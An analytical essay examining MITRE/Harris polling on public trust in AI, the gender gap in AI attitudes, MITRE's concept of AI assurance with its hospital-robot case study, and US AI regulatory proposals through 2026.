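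Lower chatbot use is probably not the main cause of women's wariness of AI, because the gender gap in use narrowed between 2024 and 2026 while the gap in attitudes did not. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women used chatbots. By 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), although the question had changed slightly. In 2024, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country; in 2026, 22% and 11% expected a positive impact on society. Jekielek's view may still be partly right, because men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and to have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%).

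The gender gap among AI experts is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, a gap of 27 points, compared with 10 in the general public. Expertise does seem to go with optimism for both sexes, since even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, but it doesn't narrow the gap. One possible reason is that women and men work in different parts of the field. The conferences Pew drew on ranged from technical development to ethics and social science.

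MITRE's own November 2022 figures also fit poorly with the idea that women are less comfortable with technology in general, which should produce a more even gap between women and men. Women were 11 points less comfortable than men with driverless ride-hailing and with AI handling federal benefits, but only 3 points less comfortable with an automated doctor. Nearly equal shares of women (62%) and men (63%) worried that AI would create or expand social bias.

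Women may instead have more to lose from AI. Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* cites job cuts among administrative assistants, retail clerks and finance staff, and women's greater worry about economic security in general. George and Manalese add sexualized deepfakes, which mostly target women and girls, and hiring systems that learn from biased data, but they consider the causes of the gap an open question. The best evidence for the economic explanation is a randomized experiment at the University of British Columbia, described in UNLEASH's *Women aren't behind on AI. They're ahead on caution required for innovation* (2026). The gender gap almost vanished when participants could be certain that adopting AI would bring a net gain in jobs. Teaching more women to use chatbots would not give them that certainty, which nobody can offer outside an experiment.

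## Public demand for transparency and regulation, and what Eris meant by AI assurance

In the July 2023 wave, 85% of respondents wanted AI to be regulated, more than twice the share who thought it was safe and secure. Digital Trends' *Most people distrust AI and want regulation, says new survey* reports the 85% figure, which MITRE left out of its press release. The release's figures by generation average 84%, which is consistent with that total.

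| Respondents who | Nov. 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI should be regulated | 82% | 85% |
| Think making AI safe and secure needs a nationwide effort by government, industry and academia | not published | 85% |
| Want companies to share their AI assurance practices before selling AI products | not published | 85% |
| Think industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70% | 81% |
| Worry that people who use AI may not be held accountable for their actions | not published | over 75% |
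| Think the federal government should give AI security research more time and funding | not published | 72% |

The 11-point rise in support for investment in assurance is far too large to be due to chance. The formula used earlier for the fall in trust gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for this rise, or 3.7 if weighting doubled the variance. For the 3-point rise in support for regulation, the same margins are 2.3 and 3.2 points, so opinion on regulation may not have changed. The starting figure for regulation is also slightly uncertain, because one of MITRE's November slides gives 81% instead of 82%.

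The comparison on assurance may also be flawed. The November statement did not explain the term, but MITRE added a definition in its September 2023 press release, "measures attesting that an AI application does what it's expected to". If Harris showed July's respondents that definition, some of the extra agreement may have come from people who now understood the statement.

### How much the answers show

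Most of these statements would have been hard to disagree with. The November wording on regulation was "I believe AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection." Anyone who disagreed would have seemed to oppose consumer protection too. The statement doesn't mention the government, so a respondent who wanted an industry body to write the rules could have agreed with it, but MITRE described the result in its slides as support for "government regulation".

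Presumably few respondents knew what MITRE meant by "assurance", though MITRE published no figures on this. The November statement called for investment in assurance measures "to protect the public", and many people probably responded to that phrase. Similarly, only 28% of the November respondents had heard of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but at least 88% rated each of its five principles important. Such answers can be sincere, but people who have just heard of an idea have not had time to consider its possible flaws.

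Like the statement on a nationwide effort, the others mentioned no drawbacks, such as delays, higher prices or rules that small companies would struggle to meet. The statement on federal research came closest, since it mentioned government funding, and it drew the least agreement of the proposals in the table. But a large majority (72%) still agreed with it, and it did not specify what the government should cut to pay for the research.

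As with the tech experts' answers, a habit of agreeing with any statement may have added several points to each result, but it can't explain the overall pattern, because respondents didn't agree with every statement. In November, Harris listed the statement on regulation alongside one about government agencies using AI to make decisions, and only 37% agreed with the second.

Support for these measures was high in every generation and party for which MITRE published figures, so no single group produced the totals. This is a reasonable response to suspicions of a partisan result, but a weaker one to complaints about wording, because a statement that almost anyone could accept would also get high support in every group.

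A more specific proposal got less support. In August 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank, released a YouGov poll of voters. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, which leaves 30% on neither side. The drop from 85% to 56% can't be attributed to wording alone, since the two polls had different sponsors and one covered only voters. Still, many people who favor regulation seem unsure what form it should take. In the YouGov poll, 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, so most people who want regulation probably want the government to do it.

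MITRE has the most direct interest in the statements about money. It runs research centers for the government, so some of the federal funding that 72% of respondents favored could go to MITRE. Its trends page describes building an assurance lab "as a national resource". When the July results came out, Robbins told Axios that more public and private investment in assurance could help address people's concerns.

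In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency then studying AI accountability, MITRE (2023) argued that it can advise without commercial or political pressure. It has no shareholders, sells no commercial products and may not lobby. It therefore has no profit motive, but like other nonprofit research organizations, it still has an interest in funding for the subjects it studies. The finding on regulation depends less on MITRE's neutrality, because other pollsters have found much the same. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, for example, describes a bipartisan belief that the government has done too little to regulate AI.

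### What Eris said assurance requires

Eris gave *Computerworld* a broader account of assurance than the one in MITRE's press release. Eris said AI must have technical, data and scientific integrity and reliably produce the results people want, "but this alone does not provide AI assurance". AI must also allow an organization to oversee it, be safe and secure, and help people achieve their goals, which means being "interpretable by and answerable to those it empowers". Eris added that AI should protect privacy, address any inequities that result from its use, and act in line with human values and rights.

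Suppose a company wants a program to rank job applicants by how likely its managers would be to hire them, and the program does this very accurately. By Eris's account, it would still lack assurance if nobody could find out why it ranked one person above another, or if it copied the managers' past discrimination. "Answerable" presumably means that people can question and overrule the program, since a program can't take responsibility as an employee can.

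This account is hard to apply because it is so broad. An engineer can measure a program's error rate, but there is no agreed test for whether the program works in humanity's best interests. Some of Eris's conditions can also conflict. For example, checking a hiring program for racial bias usually requires data on applicants' race, which some applicants would rather keep private.

Eris said assurance would leave people "better positioned to calibrate their trust in useful technologies". Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is. If a medical program is right 95% of the time on common illnesses and 60% of the time on rare ones, a doctor with calibrated trust relies on it for common illnesses and double-checks it on rare ones. Good assurance could therefore reduce people's trust in a poor product. Elsewhere, MITRE usually wrote as if trust should rise, as when it hoped education would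 increase trust.

Judged by calibration, the fall from 48% to 39% would be an improvement if the public had overestimated AI's safety in November 2022, and a setback if the public had judged it correctly. The poll measured only opinion, so it can't show which is true. In a 2024 paper on assurance, Robbins and colleagues, including Eris, wrote that trying to assure AI "in a general sense" is not very useful and may not be feasible, because the risks depend on what a system is for. But the poll's safe-and-secure question covered "today's AI technologies" as a whole, so respondents had to judge AI in that general sense.

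### The regulatory proposal of June 2023

A month before the July interviews, Eris, Robbins and three MITRE colleagues set out how they thought the government should regulate AI. MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) has different recommendations for AI built into a larger product, AI that extends what a person can do, and AI that acts on its own.

For AI inside products, Eris and the co-authors wanted existing regulators to write the rules for their own industries. The Food and Drug Administration, which already regulates some software as a medical device, would extend its rules to medical software that uses AI. Each regulated industry would also plan how to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The co-authors opposed a single agency to regulate and license AI because they expected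 AI to be part of most technology soon. They argued that a new agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators and lack their knowledge of medicine or aviation. The existing regulators would still need to hire more people who understand AI.

This works best when a product clearly belongs to one industry. A general chatbot might give medical advice in one conversation and write political propaganda in the next, the two harms Robbins mentioned to Axios. It is unclear which existing regulator would be responsible for a chatbot that did both. The co-authors proposed that companies let outside watchdogs monitor AI systems for misuse in real time, but they did not name a regulator to enforce this.

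They also opposed limits on access to computing power, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had recommended that April. They argued that such limits would be very hard to enforce worldwide, and that America's adversaries could gain an advantage if only some countries took part. They added that new methods were already reducing how much computing AI needs, citing a 2021 paper on LoRA, a technique for cheaply adapting an already trained language model. But LoRA does not make it cheap to train a large model from scratch, which the co-authors themselves put at millions of dollars, so it is a better argument against controlling who adapts models than against controlling who trains the largest ones.

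Their main requirement before deployment was an "assurance case", a method borrowed from safety-critical software. An assurance case has three parts:

- explicit claims about how the system will behave and within what limits
- evidence for those claims, such as test results
- an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claims

A developer might claim, for instance, that a program recognizes tumors in scans from a certain type of machine, and present its error rate on thousands of such scans as evidence. The developer would then have to explain why those scans resemble the ones hospitals will use, and how the program would detect an unfamiliar kind of scan and raise an alert. Many developers already publish "model cards", short documents describing what a model is for and how well it performs. In an assurance case, they must also persuade a skeptical reader that the evidence supports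 the claim.

To deal with people who use AI to do harm, the co-authors wanted systems to keep records that investigators could audit and penalties to rise with the damage. This addresses the worry, shared by more than 75% of respondents, that such people may escape accountability. But in its comments to the telecommunications agency that same month, MITRE suggested possible legal protection for people who follow a recommended process when deciding how to use AI, even if the outcome is bad. It reasoned that harsh penalties for careless use could scare people away from AI altogether. Some of the worried respondents might well have objected to this protection.

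The co-authors recommended stronger protection for critical infrastructure against AI that acts on its own, though they considered this a less likely near-term danger than people misusing AI. They also wanted more federal money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They did not want limits on research toward more general AI.

MITRE's published results do not show whether the public prefers this design. Harris asked about a nationwide effort but not who should run it, and none of the published questions concerned computing power. The framework would require a developer to prepare an assurance case before deployment but not to publish it, whereas 85% of respondents wanted companies to share their assurance practices. The YouGov result does not show whether voters preferred a new agency to existing regulators, because the published figures only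 compare support for an agency with opposition to one.

### The four-step process and the hospital robot

In their 2024 paper, Robbins and colleagues turned assurance into a procedure that an engineering team can follow. The team records its work in an assurance plan, which stays with the system and changes as new risks emerge. MITRE tried the procedure on five systems, and the paper describes one, a prototype hospital robot, in detail. A clinician gives the robot a task, and it finds the right room and patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

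To **discover assurance needs**, the team works out what the system is for, how it will interact with its surroundings and how people might misuse it. The robot had to be physically safe, but patients and clinicians also had to accept it, so the team counted wasting their time as a problem.

Next, the team characterizes and prioritizes risks by estimating how severe and how likely each harm is. For the robot, it dismissed many risks as unimportant but singled out two hazards. If the robot misidentified a patient, it could put the readings in the wrong person's record and lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment. Getting lost would usually cause less harm, mainly delays, but the team expected it to happen often.

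**Evaluate risks.** The team then tests its estimates in as much depth as the stage of the project requires. It may show users a paper prototype of an early design, while a finished system needs tests of its parts, the whole, and how people use it. The first evaluation of the robot supported the team's concern about both hazards.

**Manage risks.** Finally, the team reduces the risks it can and documents the rest. It redesigned the robot's software so that the robot could misidentify a patient only if several unlikely failures happened at once. It also added a separate positioning system, which the paper compares to indoor GPS, to detect when the robot had lost track of its location.

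The protection against misidentification depends on the checks failing independently. If three checks each failed independently once in 100 visits, all three would fail together once in a million visits. But a single mistake, such as a hospital giving two patients each other's ID tags, might defeat several checks at once, so the real rate could be far higher. These numbers are illustrative, because Robbins and colleagues report no failure rates.

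The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks relevant to the completed robot. The number rose because the new parts could fail in new ways and the team was now examining a finished system, but the increase doesn't mean that the robot had become more dangerous. The team ran tests offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants, and concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though some components could still be improved.

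The robot example is modest evidence that the process works. MITRE designed the process, used it to develop the robot and judged the result, and the paper does not compare the robot with one that engineers built by ordinary safety methods. The team also planned but did not carry out the long-term steps, such as checking later software changes. The example does show how the process can change a design before anyone relies on it. The process does not end in a simple verdict of "safe", and Robbins and colleagues accept that some people may look at the remaining risk and decide against using the system, which fits Eris's aim of calibrated trust.

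Robbins and colleagues admitted that the science of assurance was young, and compared it with cybersecurity two decades earlier. For example, there was no standard for matching the level of assurance to the harm a system could do. They concluded that progress would take significant government and industry investment. They may be right, but that conclusion would also benefit MITRE's new AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which they hoped would become a model for similar labs in other sectors.

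### Policy since the 2024 paper

Eris wrote about assurance again in 2025, with four co-authors, in a MITRE response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office was revising the national plan for AI research and wanted to secure American leadership by speeding up innovation (Garris, Robbins and colleagues, 2025, *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*). The response made four recommendations: "grand challenges" for AI research, investment in "federal frontier labs", research on assurance, and better security for American AI research (ExecutiveGov, 2025). Assurance had been the whole subject of the 2024 paper, but here it was one of the four recommendations, under the heading "AI Assurance for Trusted Innovation". The emphasis on innovation may reflect the government's request more than any change in Eris's views.

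Some of the disclosure that the poll's respondents wanted has since become law in some states and for some companies. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written plans for managing serious risks) and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework partly resembles an assurance plan, but it covers a developer's most powerful models, whereas Eris and colleagues wanted to assess each system in the setting where people use it.

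In Congress, the main proposals were still drafts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A Senate draft that September went further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

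Both drafts differ from what Eris and the co-authors recommended in 2023. They warned against aiming regulation only at big technology companies. A federal power to block models is also closer to the central licensing they opposed than to rules set industry by industry. Either draft could replace some of the disclosure rules states have passed, so the public would not necessarily learn more about AI products than it does now. A safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
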